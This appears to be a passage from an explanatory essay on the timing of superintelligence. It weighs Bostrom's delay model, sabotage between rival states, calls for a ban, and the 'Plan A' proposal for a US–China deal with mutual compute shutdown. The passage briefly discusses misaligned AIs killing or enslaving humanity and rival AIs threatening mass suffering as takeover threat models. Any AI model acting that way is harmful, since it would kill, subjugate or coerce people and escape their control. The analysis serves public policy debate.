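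The outcome depends heavily on what the rival destroys and when. If it cuts the connections an AI would need to run factories around the world, researchers still have an AI to study, but if it destroys the AI's data centre, they have almost nothing. They would also have almost nothing under a treaty that turns off most of the world's AI chips, as in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state would try to strike before another state's AI research began to accelerate on its own, probably well before the stage at which Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest.

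Sabotage may also make the leader more reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 and has an enmity of 0.6 accepts a 50% chance of disaster. Sabotage is unlikely to reduce the enmity, and if it cuts the lead to 0.2 without slowing the rival, the accepted chance rises to 67%.

### If the AI would kill everyone anyway

People who want superintelligence soon often point to the sick and the old, who may die before it arrives if it is delayed. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky gives his and Nate Soares's answer. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on building superintelligence. They accept that people would die because of a delay if superintelligence were going to help them, but they expect it to kill "exactly the same people".

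The break-even table supports them on this point, since people lose almost nothing by waiting as the risk approaches 100%. So does Bostrom's model, in which the best wait at a 99% risk is about 16 years if safety progress is 10% a year, and it is best never to launch if there is no progress. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the risk is and how quickly safety work can reduce it, both of which the model takes as given.

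Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the choice between superintelligence now and no cures. They argue that researchers can develop gene therapy and cancer vaccines without it, and use narrow AIs to speed up the work. People who die too soon could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Bostrom answered similar suggestions from readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that better preservation or anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait. But he said that progress against ageing has been slow and that almost nobody signs up for preservation, even though he thinks there is a decent chance that it already works.

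Finally, they say that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to put their families in danger for a cure, or asked the families. Bostrom's formula shows how far people's interests could differ. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, someone who expects to live five more years does best with an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live 60 more years should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since many of them are old, ill or poor.

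An elderly ruler who thought only of himself could therefore accept a risk that would horrify most of his citizens. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), a forerunner of Bostrom's model, concludes that sharing safety techniques with selfish actors may not always reduce the danger, because they accept riskier gambles than humanity should. Such a ruler might hold back at a 60% risk but launch once a shared technique lowered it to 30%.

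### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's model counts only people who are alive now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered everyone who might ever live and found that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, for example, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just over a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.7 points when only people alive now count.

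In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, one of the paper's harshest critics, reads it as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Several LessWrong readers objected that even people who care only about those now alive should count what those people want, which often includes a future for their children and for humanity. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this narrow view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one and wanted to find out what it implies. He also warns that the model doesn't support any particular policy by itself, because nobody can simply choose the date.

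Another argument challenges the appeal to future generations. Unlike an asteroid, misaligned AIs that killed everyone might build a civilisation of their own, and might be conscious and have good lives. Someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible, and doesn't care whose it is, can't assume that this future would be worthless. To justify delay on behalf of future generations, that person needs a further premise, such as that the AIs wouldn't be conscious, that they would create less wellbeing than people would, or that the human species matters for its own sake.

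This is a fair challenge to one argument for delay, but it doesn't answer others. The AIs' civilisation might contain no conscious beings, and a short delay would be worth accepting to find out. Killing eight billion people would also be a terrible wrong to them, however happy their successors were.

A more practical gap is that the model assumes a launch either kills everyone or gives the survivors long, good lives. A misaligned AI might leave many people alive, so Bostrom suggests that the risk could instead represent the expected share of people who die. By that measure, a takeover that killed half of humanity would count as half a catastrophe, but only if the survivors still got long, good lives. LessWrong readers feared that a superintelligence loyal to a few powerful people could instead leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Rival AIs might also threaten each other with mass suffering,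 which would be another reason to wait longer than the model suggests.

### A proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026, the same month AI company employees called for the means to slow down, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a ten-year delay. In the scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast.

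The deal bans runaway intelligence explosions but lets AI keep improving. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Many medical benefits might therefore arrive long before superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, could mean a wait of decades.

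Plan A is meant to make the deal work without trust. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the countries would jointly control new chips, know where the old ones were and audit each other's data centres. Companies would also share their research. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

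Each country would also be able to shut down the other's compute. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes an arrangement with Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This is close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that both sides would agree to it beforehand and know exactly how the other could stop them.

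The plan's main defence against a rival that refuses to join, or joins and cheats, is that the rival would have too few chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that countries could declare about 99% of the world's compute. A secret project would have only the rest and would fall behind. This argument is strong at first but could weaken over ten years. If the world's compute grew a hundredfold, a hidden 1% of the new total would equal all the compute that existed at the start. A secret project could also read the research that everyone else was sharing without sharing its own discoveries.

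Friedman doubts that other countries would join as easily as the plan assumes, because they would bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and exemptions. He also warns that a country could be tempted to seize or destroy exposed data centres, especially during a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that either side could use its switch for reasons unrelated to safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, destroying both countries' compute might leave China better off than America.

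Kokotajlo gives Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and thinks it would still carry about a 15% chance of catastrophe. At today's death rate, about 600 million people, or 7.3% of the world's population, would die during the ten extra years. If a superintelligence in 2030 would have saved them all, and a catastrophe means everyone dies, Plan A saves lives only if the risk of catastrophe without it is above about 21%. Medical progress during the slower decade would lower that threshold, and a war over the data centres would raise it.
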